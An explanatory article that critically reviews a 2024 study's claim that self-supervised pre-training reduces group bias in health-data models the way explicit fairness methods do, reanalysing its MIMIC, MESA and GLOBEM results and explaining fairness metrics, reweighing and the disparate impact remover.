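# Does unsupervised pre-training reduce bias the way explicit fairness methods do?

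## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Self-supervised pre-training, which some researchers call unsupervised pre-training, trains a model on unlabelled data using a task made from the data itself. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on labelled examples of the task it will perform. The combination suits fields such as medicine, where raw records are plentiful and labels are scarce. Models in these fields can also serve some people worse than others. Researchers measure this as a group gap, which is a difference in performance or decisions between groups defined by a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which nobody should face unfair treatment.

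Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* that pre-training followed by fine-tuning narrows gaps between groups as a side effect. In their discussion section, they wrote that pre-training "acts akin to pre-processing, removing discriminatory signals by learning from unlabeled data", and that fine-tuning "operates like an in-processing method" through its regularising effect, which limits how closely the model fits its labels. Pre-processing and in-processing are types of methods designed to make models fairer. They are therefore suggesting implicit mitigation, in which training that wasn't designed for fairness reduces bias in the way these methods do.

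The authors made the suggestion in two sentences, as a parallel, and stated that they were not proposing a new mitigation method. Their experiments, on hospital, sleep and depression data, compared pre-trained models with models that learned from labels alone, and included no pre-processing or in-processing method. The parallel is therefore an interpretation of their results that they did not test. They called for comparisons with models "designed explicitly for bias reduction", citing Just Train Twice, a 2021 method that retrains a model with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong. An earlier workshop version, *Evaluating Fairness in Self-supervised and Supervised Models for Sequential Data* (2024), reported a fairness benefit without drawing the parallel.

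### The training recipe

In the first stage the developer trains an encoder, the part of the model that turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. Yfantidou and colleagues used contrastive learning. For each record, such as 48 hours of heart rate and blood pressure from an intensive care unit, the software makes two copies and randomly alters them by rescaling the signal or turning it upside down (these alterations are called augmentations). The encoder turns both copies into representations, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps these into the space where training compares them. Training adjusts the encoder so that copies of the same record are close together in that space and copies of different records are far apart. This objective doesn't use diagnoses, deaths or patients' race.

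In the second stage, the developer replaces the projection head with a classification head and trains the model on labelled examples, such as records of which patients died in hospital. The main choice is how much of the encoder to freeze, or leave unchanged, during this training. If every encoder layer is frozen, only the new head learns from the labels, whereas if none are, pre-training provides only the encoder's starting weights. The study's encoder had three layers, and the researchers tried freezing different combinations of them. Their comparison model had a similar architecture but was trained on labels from the start.

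They expected smaller gaps because a model that learns its whole representation from labels can build the errors in those labels into it. A pre-trained encoder first learns its representation without labels, and in their view fine-tuning has limited room to distort that representation afterwards. They also warned that pre-training can absorb bias from the unlabelled data and that fine-tuning can amplify it.

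### Where fairness methods intervene

An explicit fairness method is designed to reduce either a specified gap between groups or the loss on the worst-served group. Researchers usually sort these methods by when they are applied.

- Pre-processing methods change the data or the representation before anyone trains the predictor. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists reweighting, resampling, and representation learning that hides sensitive information while keeping what predicts the outcome.
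- In-processing methods change the training of the predictor, often by adding a penalty for group gaps to the quantity that training minimises.
- Post-processing methods leave the trained model alone and adjust its outputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, did this by setting different decision thresholds for different groups.

The analogy fits in timing, since pre-training changes the representation before there is a predictor and fine-tuning happens while the predictor learns. It fits less well in objectives. A fairness method that learns a representation includes a term or constraint for hiding the protected attribute, and an in-processing method includes one for narrowing the gap. Plain contrastive pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning have neither.

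Self-supervised pre-training is easy to confuse with versions of it built for fairness. In the survey *Fairness in machine learning*, presented in April 2026, de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues wrote that self-supervised methods can be treated as pre-processing steps, because people typically use them to enforce fairness constraints before a supervised task. That describes the versions built for fairness, but the survey also cites the 2024 study, whose pre-training enforced no such constraint.

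### Labels, sampling and measured inputs

Whether pre-training could help depends on what causes a gap between groups. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women. Collecting more pictures of women reduces the problem, because the original sample had too few. In the second, her colleague finds that his hiring model rarely rates women as suitable. Collecting more data on women doesn't help him, because the model learned from human ratings that marked women down, and the new ratings come from the same raters.

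The hiring case is an example of label bias, which is systematic error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. Label bias can also be a difference in annotators' care or style, as when they outline one group's medical images less precisely. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) includes such differences in its definition.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of sampling and labels by deliberately damaging training data. They used seven datasets and measured the gap between groups in true-positive rates, the share of real positive cases that a model finds. Removing the disadvantaged group from training made little difference in most datasets, though in a set of chest X-rays the gap between men and women rose from 0.01 to 0.06. Corrupting the labels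 had a much larger effect. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the women's positive X-rays as negative, the gap rose to 0.09, and when they relabelled all of them, it reached 0.48. They warned that this does not justify neglecting inclusion. Their test sets were also plain samples of the original data, so any label bias already there remained in the labels used to measure the gap.

The measured inputs can also cause bias. An input may be less accurate for one group, or it may be a proxy that reveals the protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues found that strong proxies made label bias worse. An important input may also be missing. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives an example in which public service predicts applicants' success and is more common among women. If the model has no record of public service, it uses other inputs that vary with gender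 as substitutes, and so treats men and women differently even though every label is correct. In practice, this kind of bias can be hard to distinguish from label bias.

Unsupervised pre-training does not use labels, so label bias is the kind of bias it could most plausibly keep out, but only until fine-tuning uses the labels. Unlabelled records leave out the same people and have the same faulty or missing measurements as labelled records from the same hospital.

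### Measuring a group gap

The figures below are invented. A model predicts who will repay a loan, and a positive prediction means that the person gets one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded as repaying | 40 | 20 |
| – of these, predicted to repay | 32 | 12 |
| Recorded as defaulting | 60 | 80 |
| – of these, predicted to repay | 8 | 8 |
| Positive predictions | 40% | 20% |
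| True-positive rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 13.3% | 10% |
| Error rate | 16% | 16% |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Here the rates are 40% and 20%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy this measure by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also object that it rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in outcomes. In the table, a model that made no mistakes would still approve 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

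They proposed equalized odds instead, which requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. With Ŷ for the prediction, Y for the recorded outcome and G for the group, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The predictions in the table fail equalized odds because the groups' true positive rates differ by 20 points and their false positive rates by 3.3 points. A perfect predictor would pass. Ferrara (2026) recounts in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that when groups differ in their underlying rates, a model cannot, outside special cases, satisfy equalized odds and also be calibrated, meaning that a given score implies the same chance of repayment in every group.

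Equalized odds is also calculated from recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose 25 people in group B really repaid, but the lender wrongly recorded five of them as defaulters. If the model had learned to reject those five, the table would look the same, but the real true-positive rate in group B would be 12 out of 25, or 48%. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias can go unnoticed in this way when it is present in both the training and test data.

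Ratio measures divide one group's rate by the other's, so 1 means parity. Here, group B's rate is divided by group A's. The ratio of positive predictions, known as the disparate impact ratio, is 0.5. The false-negative ratio, which compares the shares of good borrowers turned away, is 40% over 20%, or 2. The ratio of overall error rates is 1. The workshop version of the 2024 study relied on this last ratio and counted values from 0.8 to 1.25 as fair. An overall error ratio of 1 does not require equal false-positive and false-negative rates, although Yfantidou and colleagues described the measure that way. In the table, the ratio is 1 even though the model turns away good borrowers in group B twice as often as those in group A.

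The full paper used five other ratios and summarised each as a parity deviation, |1 − ratio|, counting values below 0.2 as acceptable. In the table, the deviation is 0.5 for disparate impact and 1 for false negatives. These values depend on which group is the denominator. Dividing A by B instead of B by A changes the false-negative ratio from 2 to 0.5 and halves the deviation, even though the predictions are the same.

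Cut-offs like this resemble a rule of thumb in US employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) adapted the rule for machine learning in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*. The regulation covers selection for jobs, not how often a hospital model misses a dying patient. Its full text, which *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints, adds that smaller differences may still count and that small samples may call for further evidence, so a deviation of 0.19 does not prove that a model is fair.

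### What would count as mitigation

A smaller gap after pre-training could have several explanations, and only some of them would support the analogy. Three tests help to separate them.

A step such as pre-training passes the **gap test** if it makes the gaps between groups smaller than in the same model trained without it. The two models should share an architecture, labelled data and test set, or something other than the step may have caused the difference.

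The step passes the **mechanism test** if it lowers the gap by acting on signal linked to the group, such as a proxy or a biased label, and not by chance or lost accuracy.

Chance can easily produce a gap between groups when one is small. Only 20 people in group B repaid, so two changed predictions move its true-positive rate by ten points. A 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about −5 to 45 points, so these data cannot establish that a gap exists. For this reason, Ferrara argues for replacing single estimates and fixed thresholds with statistical tests.

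A loss of accuracy can also close a gap. If the model found only 24 of group A's 40 good borrowers instead of 32, both groups would have a true-positive rate of 60%. Eight more people in group A would be denied loans they would have repaid, and nobody in group B would gain one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and points out that explicit fairness methods often do it too. A method designed for fairness can therefore still fail the mechanism test.

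An effect passes the **control test** if someone can predict when it will appear or adjust its size. Ceccon and colleagues give a small example of prediction. From measurements of two datasets, they expected that removing the input most closely tied to the protected attribute would help greatly in the dataset with strong proxies and hardly at all in the one with weak proxies. When they removed it from both, the results matched. For pre-training, an equivalent would be a measurement of the unlabelled data, or a setting such as the choice of augmentation, that would let a developer reliably predict how far a gap will move.

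There is a reasonable case for relying on the gap test alone. People who are refused a loan are harmed by the decision however the model reached it. De Bodt and colleagues focus on outcomes because a procedure that looks neutral can still discriminate. Hardt and colleagues deliberately made their measure "oblivious", meaning that it depends only on predictions, outcomes and group membership. Outsiders often have no other information, and looking inside a model requires disputable assumptions about what its inputs mean. A hospital choosing between two finished models for its own patients could reasonably take the one with the smaller gap if it had tested both on enough patients and no group was worse off.

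The analogy requires more, because "removing discriminatory signals" describes a mechanism. Hardt and colleagues also proved that oblivious measures cannot always distinguish situations with different dependencies among the protected attribute, the inputs and the outcome, even where people would judge those situations differently. A pre-trained model that had discarded group-linked signal could produce the same table as one that had kept all of it.

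## The health-data experiments behind the claim

The claim rests on two rounds of experiments. In the workshop version, Yfantidou and colleagues trained more than 30 models to predict deaths in intensive care. In the full paper, they kept that task, added sleep and depression data, and compared more than 100 models.

### Three sets of health records

| | MIMIC | MESA | GLOBEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18,100 | 1,817 | 497 |
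| Records | 21,100 | 2.2 million | 8,100 |
| Contents of one record | 48 hours of clinical measurements (76 inputs) | 101 readings of movement and light (5 inputs) | 28 days of phone use, sleep, location and other behaviour (1,390 inputs) |
| Prediction | Death in hospital | Asleep or awake | Depression |
| Protected attributes | Age, race, gender, language, insurance | Age, race, sex | Race, gender, disability |
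| Largest racial group | White, 70% | White, 38% | Asian, 50% |

The MIMIC records come from one Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012, and researchers already knew that models trained on them performed worse for some patients than for others. In *Peeking into a black box*, Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022) audited an earlier supervised model for the same mortality task. Its predictions were less accurate for Black patients than for white patients. They were also less accurate for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, than for privately insured patients who died at a similar rate. The supervised network in the 2024 study had the same weaknesses, so there were gaps for pre-training to narrow.

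The source of the labels matters too, because the argument is about errors in labels. A death in hospital is hard to record wrongly, although unequal care can affect who dies. The sleep labels come from overnight recordings of the body's signals. Only the depression labels are self-reported, and those reports could be less accurate for some groups than for others. Yfantidou and colleagues did not estimate the label error in any dataset or deliberately corrupt labels, as Ceccon and colleagues later did. Their experiments can show whether gaps were smaller after pre-training, but not whether pre-training had kept biased labels from affecting the model.

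### The pre-trained network and its supervised twin

The encoder has three convolutional layers, which slide short filters along a record and calculate how strongly each filter matches at each moment. Filters in the first layer cover 24 time steps, a full day of MIMIC readings, and those in the next two cover 16 and 8. The encoder keeps the strongest response from each of the last layer's 96 filters, so it represents each record as a list of 96 numbers.

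The researchers pre-trained this encoder for 200 passes through the data, then added a classification head and trained on labels for 100 passes. They trained its supervised counterpart to classify from the start, without the contrastive stage.

The researchers compared six fine-tuning setups, freezing all three layers of the pre-trained encoder, the first two, the first and last, only the first, only the middle, or none. They called the fully frozen version a linear probe, which normally means a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. Their version could learn slightly more because its classification head had a hidden layer.

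Their main results come from freezing only the middle layer. On MIMIC, the encoder and head together have about 153,000 adjustable weights, with about 33,000 of them in the middle layer. Freezing that layer still lets fine-tuning change nearly four fifths of the network, which is a loose constraint for a stage they compare to an in-processing method.

### The accuracy and fairness measures

The experiments used AUC to measure accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a model that guesses at random scores 0.5.

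For fairness they calculated five ratios between groups. On MIMIC, where a positive prediction means death, the ratios compare:

- the share of patients whom the model expects to die (disparate impact)
- the share of survivors whom it expects to die (false-positive rate)
- the share of deaths that it misses (false-negative rate)
- the share of predicted deaths who survive (false discovery rate)
- the share of predicted survivors who die (false omission rate).

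They averaged the parity deviations, |1 − ratio|, so a ratio of 2 counts for twice as much as a ratio of 0.5.

The ratios can also hide differences within a group. The appendix gives one value per ratio for each attribute, even insurance, which has five categories, so the researchers must have merged categories into two groups. On MIMIC, the supervised model's AUC was 0.762 for Black patients and 0.955 for Hispanic patients, compared with 0.839 overall, so a group that contains both could look close to average.

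### The reported improvement

| | Supervised AUC | Pre-trained AUC | Supervised deviation | Pre-trained deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.839 | 0.829 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| MESA | 0.830 | 0.811 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| GLOBEM | 0.534 | 0.524 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Yfantidou and colleagues reported these reductions in deviation as 13% on MIMIC and 30% on GLOBEM. The GLOBEM figure is the source of the paper's headline claim of "up to a 30% increase in fairness", although the rounded values in the table give 26%. In the workshop version, they had used only the ratio of overall error rates. On MIMIC, that ratio's deviation fell from 0.125 to 0.095, which they reported as a 27% decrease with p < 0.05, without naming the statistical test.

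The authors suggested that MESA showed no difference because telling sleep from waking is a simple task, or because the groups in that dataset are more balanced. The ratios in their appendix support the general idea that there was little to improve, since on average they lie only 0.02 from parity for both models. MESA therefore provides no evidence for or against implicit mitigation.

### Accuracy within each group

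On MIMIC, the difference in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 0.19 to 0.18 for race and from 0.20 to 0.16 for insurance.

| MIMIC patients | Supervised AUC | Pre-trained AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black (worst-served by race) | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Hispanic (best-served by race) | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| Medicaid (worst-served by insurance) | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Self-pay (best-served by insurance) | 0.983 | 0.944 |

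The gaps narrowed through levelling down, since the model became less accurate for the best-served patients and did not become more accurate for Black or Medicaid patients. After pre-training, AUC fell for 13 of the 15 groups and rose only for Asian patients and those with government insurance. The losses were small, though, and the confidence intervals overlap.

*Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026), a later study of electrocardiograms, found a similar trade-off. In predicting heart failure, a self-supervised model had smaller racial gaps than a supervised one, but the supervised model was more accurate within every racial group.

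Some of the MIMIC figures also depend on very few deaths. In the workshop version, Yfantidou and colleagues gave counts of 17,903 and 3,236, which add up to the full set of records, so the test set probably had 3,236. Röösli and colleagues found that Hispanic patients accounted for 3.2% of stays and that 7.3% of those in the test data died. That would mean about 100 Hispanic patients in the test set, with seven or eight deaths. The AUC for Hispanic patients would fall by the reported 0.018 if the model ranked one of the patients who died below 13 more survivors.

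Yfantidou and colleagues found that the smaller a group was, the further its AUC tended to lie from the overall AUC, and that groups making up more than 35% of the population were close to it. When they fitted a curve to this relationship, the pre-trained model's curve lay closer to parity. On MIMIC the typical change was slight, with a median reduction of 0.004 in a group's distance from the overall AUC.

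A more basic problem with the GLOBEM result is that neither model clearly predicts depression better than guessing. The 95% confidence intervals for overall AUC both include 0.5, running from 0.49 to 0.57 for the supervised model and from 0.49 to 0.56 for the pre-trained one. Random guesses would give every group the same expected AUC, so a model can narrow the gaps between groups by predicting less well.

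The results by group fit that explanation. White users and men were the only groups for whom the supervised model's interval lay entirely above 0.5. After pre-training, the AUC fell from 0.651 to 0.524 for white users and from 0.576 to 0.538 for men, and no group's interval lay entirely above 0.5. The AUC rose towards or past 0.5 for some groups, including biracial users (from 0.449 to 0.526) and people in the "other" gender category (from 0.25 to 0.571, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.0).

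For disabled users, by contrast, AUC fell from 0.613 to 0.323, so the pre-trained model usually ranked a disabled person without depression above one with it. The intervals for this small group are wide (0.41 to 0.80 before, 0.17 to 0.51 after), so the size of the fall is uncertain. It is still the largest loss in the study, and it occurred on the dataset with the largest reported gain in fairness.

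### Which error gaps narrowed

The appendix also lists the individual ratios, so we can see which kinds of error became more equal. The table below averages the deviations for MIMIC over its five protected attributes.

| Deviation from parity on MIMIC | Supervised | Pre-trained, middle layer frozen | Pre-trained, all layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths (disparate impact) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
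| False-positive rate | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| False-negative rate | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| False discovery rate | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| False omission rate | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.256 | 0.251 | 0.273 |

The overall averages differ by 2%, not the reported 13%. The paper does not explain how the ratios were combined, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

The average also combines two kinds of error that changed in opposite directions. With the middle layer frozen, the pre-trained model spread false alarms more evenly across groups than the supervised model, but it spread missed deaths, the false negatives, less evenly. The deviation in false-negative rates rose by more than half overall and increased for every attribute except gender. Yfantidou and colleagues describe false negatives in healthcare as potentially life-threatening. A hospital that used the model to find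 patients at risk might reasonably conclude that the supervised version was fairer.

The false omission rate makes up about half of each average, but it is hard to interpret here because 16.0% of patients aged 65 or over died, compared with 9.8% of younger patients. When one group dies more often, a larger share of its predicted survivors will usually die, even if the model detects deaths equally well in both groups. Leaving out the false omission rate increases the pre-trained model's advantage to 14%, while leaving out gender instead eliminates the advantage and gives the supervised model the lower average. Because the result depends so much on which measures are included, it is weak evidence of a general effect.

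On GLOBEM, the pre-trained model's appendix ratios have a lower average deviation, 0.186 against 0.234. About four fifths of this 21% reduction comes from race. For disability, the average barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.20, because improvements in other ratios were offset by the ratio of false-negative rates (missed cases), which went from 0.96, close to parity, to 1.48.

The uneven treatment of ratios above and below 1 does not explain these results. With the absolute logarithm of the ratio, which treats 2 and 0.5 alike, the averages are 0.21 and 0.20 on MIMIC and 0.23 and 0.17 on GLOBEM. The more serious objection to the GLOBEM figures is that neither model could predict depression.

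The researchers also counted how many ratios deviated by less than 0.2. On MIMIC, the model with the middle layer frozen had 19 of 25 ratios in that range, the fully frozen model had 17 and the supervised model had 14. These counts are better evidence for pre-training than the averages are. The researchers wrote that their best pre-trained model had the highest count, or tied for it, on every attribute in MIMIC and GLOBEM, but insurance on MIMIC is an exception. For that attribute, the fully frozen model had four of five ratios in range, the best pre-trained model had three and the supervised model had two.

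Even that order depends on the cut-off. Two of the supervised model's insurance ratios were about 1.22, just outside the limit. Under the range used in the workshop version, 0.8 to 1.25, the supervised model would have four ratios in range and the best pre-trained model would still have three.

### The effect of freezing layers

Yfantidou and colleagues plotted parity deviation against which layers they froze and saw a U shape on MIMIC and GLOBEM. Deviation was high when they froze all the layers, lowest when they froze only the middle layer, and higher again when they froze none. They called the middle setting a "sweet spot" that keeps some general knowledge from the raw data while letting the model learn from labels.

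The U shape fits poorly with the idea that labels are the main source of bias. If they were, the fully frozen encoder should be the least biased, because labels never change its weights. On MIMIC, however, it had a larger average deviation than the supervised model. It predicted death for one gender 1.9 times as often as for the other, and its false-positive rates differed by a factor of 2.2. But it treated insurance groups more evenly than either of the other models, so the effect of pre-training alone varied greatly by attribute.

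Accuracy offers another explanation for the U. The published version of the paper gives the AUC for every setting.

| Frozen layers | MIMIC | MESA | GLOBEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 | 0.832 | 0.487 |
| Middle | 0.829 | 0.811 | 0.524 |
| First | 0.695 | 0.804 | 0.482 |
| Two layers (two versions) | 0.596, 0.691 | 0.797, 0.805 | 0.516, 0.478 |
| All | 0.657 | 0.797 | 0.464 |
| Supervised twin | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.534 |

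On MIMIC, only the version with the middle layer frozen came close to the supervised model's performance. It was also the fairest version, so the high deviations in the others may partly reflect poor models with erratic errors. The result for the version with nothing frozen is especially odd. Its AUC was almost 0.1 lower than the supervised model's, even though the two have much the same architecture, are equally free to learn from labels, and differ mainly in their starting weights.

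Full fine-tuning does not usually reduce performance this much on intensive-care data. *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-supervised learning in intensive care, compared a contrastive encoder that had every layer fine-tuned with a supervised model of the same architecture. In predicting hospital deaths on a newer version of MIMIC, the encoder scored 0.568 and the supervised model 0.565 on a precision-based accuracy measure, averaged over five random seeds. The comparison with the 2024 result is indirect because the encoder and contrastive task were different, but it suggests that the low score in 2024 came from that particular training setup, and that the high deviation with nothing frozen may not be a general feature of fine-tuning.

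Yfantidou and colleagues did not report how much their results varied between random seeds, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between two freezing settings is chance. They could also choose among six versions of the pre-trained model to find a good balance of accuracy and fairness, but had no equivalent set of supervised versions. On MIMIC and GLOBEM, they could have picked the middle setting on AUC alone, since it was the most accurate pre-trained version. On MESA, the version with nothing frozen had a higher AUC than the middle setting and slightly exceeded the supervised model.

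The researchers left out two comparisons that would have made the source of any benefit clearer. The first is a network with random starting weights and a frozen middle layer, which would separate the effect of pre-training from that of having fewer weights to adjust. The second is an explicit fairness method applied to the supervised network. Without these comparisons, even a reliable improvement over the supervised network would not show that pre-training works as well as a method designed for fairness, or in the same way.

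### Training with few labels

Pre-training is most attractive when labels are scarce, and the researchers tested this case on MIMIC. They drew between 10 and 150 labelled records from each ethnic group and used only those to fine-tune the pre-trained model and to train the supervised one. With up to 20 records per group, the two models had similar parity deviations. From 40 records up, the pre-trained model's deviation fell faster. The researchers concluded that the pre-trained model needs fewer labels to become fair.

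If the researchers sampled without regard to outcome, 40 Hispanic patients would include only about three deaths, since 8.1% of Hispanic patients in the data died. They did not report the AUC of these models, so it is unclear whether the pre-trained version was fairer and still useful or closer to guessing.

There is better evidence that pre-training helps accuracy in this situation. Ill and colleagues found that a different kind of pre-training, in which the model fills in hidden measurements, beat supervised training at predicting hospital mortality with every amount of labelled data they tried. They cautioned that their five runs per model do not establish fairness between subgroups.

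### Group differences in the representations

The paper's explanation for its results depends on what the encoder learned, and the researchers examined this in two ways. They began by comparing the internal representations of the supervised and pre-trained models, using an index called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let H and J hold the two models' representations of the same patients, with one row per patient and each column shifted to have a mean of zero. Then

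CKA = ‖HᵀJ‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ × ‖JᵀJ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The index is 1 if the two models arrange the patients in the same way, up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

The researchers calculated CKA separately for each group on MIMIC. The two models' early layers were similar, and the later ones diverged. The models were also more similar on the groups they served best. The median difference in CKA between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.016 for language, 0.12 for gender, 0.14 for race and 0.22 for insurance. The supervised model's AUC gaps follow the same order, at 0.01, 0.03, 0.19 and 0.20. The paper's statement that the similarity gap was up to 13 times greater comes from dividing the insurance difference by the language difference, which is close to zero.

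Yfantidou and colleagues proposed that the pre-trained model picks up patterns in poorly served groups that the supervised model misses. That is possible, but CKA measures only whether two representations differ, not which is fairer. It also tends to be high in small samples. With two patients, it equals 1 for any two models that tell them apart. Hispanic and self-pay patients, whose representations were most similar across the two models, are among the smallest groups. Sample size can't explain the difference between men and women, who are both numerous, but it could have enlarged the differences between racial groups and between insurance groups.

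The other analysis, in an appendix, bears directly on the phrase "removing discriminatory signals". For each demographic group, the researchers found the patient most central to the group in the representation. The average distance between these patients was 4.32 in the supervised model and 7.34 in the pre-trained one, or 70% larger. The researchers concluded that the pre-trained model's decisions are partly influenced by "representations specific to protected attributes".

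In the pre-trained model, the groups' typical patients were further apart. If pre-training worked like a pre-processing method that hides race or insurance from a predictor, patients from different groups should have become harder to tell apart. Contrastive training may preserve the differences between groups because they help it tell one record from another.

The distances are not conclusive, because two networks can represent the same information on different scales. If every distance in the pre-trained representation were 70% larger, the groups would be no easier to separate. Comparing distances within one model avoids this problem, and the researchers did this for insurance type. In the pre-trained model, Medicaid patients were closer to one another than to self-pay patients. The supervised model did not have this pattern.

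The measurements also appear to come from the fine-tuned model, so they do not show whether pre-training or fine-tuning separated the groups. The separation also need not cause unfair decisions, since the groups differ in age and illness, and a classifier can ignore information in its representation. A more direct test would have been to train a classifier to predict race or insurance from each representation after pre-training and again after fine-tuning.

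Later work has sometimes described the finding more strongly than the evidence supports. Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026), whose *FairSSL* method builds fairness into pre-training, cite the 2024 study as showing that self-supervised learning can learn "fairer representations". But the study's evidence of fairness is about predictions, and its appendix suggests that the representation kept more group information. In their comparison of methods, however, Cheong and colleagues list the study as having no bias mitigation. They also consider it unclear whether and when self-supervised learning from several kinds of data changes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

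### The authors' interpretation

Yfantidou and colleagues expected contrastive learning to help because it trains the encoder to ignore differences between altered copies of a record, a goal they saw as similar to debiasing. They also hypothesised that pre-training acts as an information bottleneck, which compresses the input and may lose biased signals. They did not measure compression, and they acknowledged that nobody had separated the effect of the contrastive objective from that of design choices such as augmentation. Their two augmentations, rescaling a signal and turning it upside down, have no obvious connection to race, insurance or disability.

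Despite the headline figure, they cautioned that self-supervised learning may not remove every disparity, especially when the data are poor or biased, and that developers should treat it as one part of a broader strategy. They called for more research on why the two models represent poorly served groups so differently. Where unfairness comes from small samples or missing variables, they recommended collecting more data instead of restricting the model.

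## How explicit fairness methods work

Yfantidou and colleagues likened pre-training to pre-processing and fine-tuning to in-processing. Pre-processing and in-processing each cover several methods with different targets. Nearly all of these methods require a group label for every person in the training data.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data is not enough to remove bias. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on census records with and without people's sex. In the US data, the share of men predicted to have a high income exceeded the share of women by 16.5 percentage points when the model could use sex, and by 16.7 points when it could not. In Dutch data on occupations, the gap fell from 34.9 to 17.9 points. Other inputs serve as proxies for sex. The US records, for example, list people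 as husbands or wives. Pre-training has the same problem, since an encoder that is never given a patient's race may still pick up signs of it from other measurements.

### Reweighing

Reweighing is a pre-processing method that leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. It needs each person's group and label. Kamiran and Calders give a person in group a with label y the weight

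w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y),

where P(a) is the share of people in the group, P(y) is the share with the label, and P(a, y) is the share with both. The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is.

Suppose group A has 60 people, 30 with a positive label, and group B has 40 people, 10 with a positive label.

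| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 30 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Group A, negative | 30 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Group B, positive | 10 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Group B, negative | 30 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 24 |

Before weighting, 50% of group A and 25% of group B have a positive label. After weighting, the share is 40% in both groups. The developer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records, and the model does not need group membership as an input to make predictions. Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also describe a version that duplicates or drops records until each row reaches its weighted count.

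A more intrusive alternative, called massaging, changes the labels. In the example, it would make six of group A's positive labels negative and six of group B's negative labels positive, again giving 40% in each group. A preliminary model ranks people by how likely they are to be positive, and the method relabels those nearest the borderline. In the tests, massaging and a form of sampling that also concentrates on borderline cases gave better trade-offs between the gap and accuracy than plain reweighing. With borderline sampling, a decision tree's gap on the US census data fell from 16.5 to 3.3 points, while its accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%.

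Reweighing equalises the labels in the training data, not the predictions. Kamiran and Calders reason that a model trained on balanced data will probably discriminate less, but the weights do not guarantee it. Reweighing also removes the whole difference in labels between groups. In MIMIC, where older patients die more often, reweighing by age would count each death under 65 as about 1.35 deaths and each death at 65 or older as about 0.82. If older patients really are at greater risk, the weighted data misrepresent that risk.

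### The disparate impact remover

The method in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* keeps the labels and changes the inputs. For each numerical input, it finds a person's rank within their own group, then replaces their value with the median of all the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two values.

The paper illustrates this with invented test scores. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so the method gives both 625. After the repair, the scores have the same distribution in both groups and no longer reveal anyone's sex, but the strongest candidates in each group still rank first.

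A developer can also repair the data partially, using a setting λ between 0 and 1:

new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value.

At λ = 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5. Smaller values of λ keep more of the original information and more of the difference between the groups.

The paper also includes a test for whether a dataset needs repair, based on how well people's group can be predicted from the other inputs. Suppose a lender approves 40% of group A and 20% of group B. Someone who knew only the decisions could guess that approved people belong to A and rejected people to B. This guess would be wrong for 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two, would be 40%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Any unequal decision rule therefore gives some information about the group. So if nobody can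 predict the group from the inputs, no rule that uses only those inputs can treat the groups very differently.

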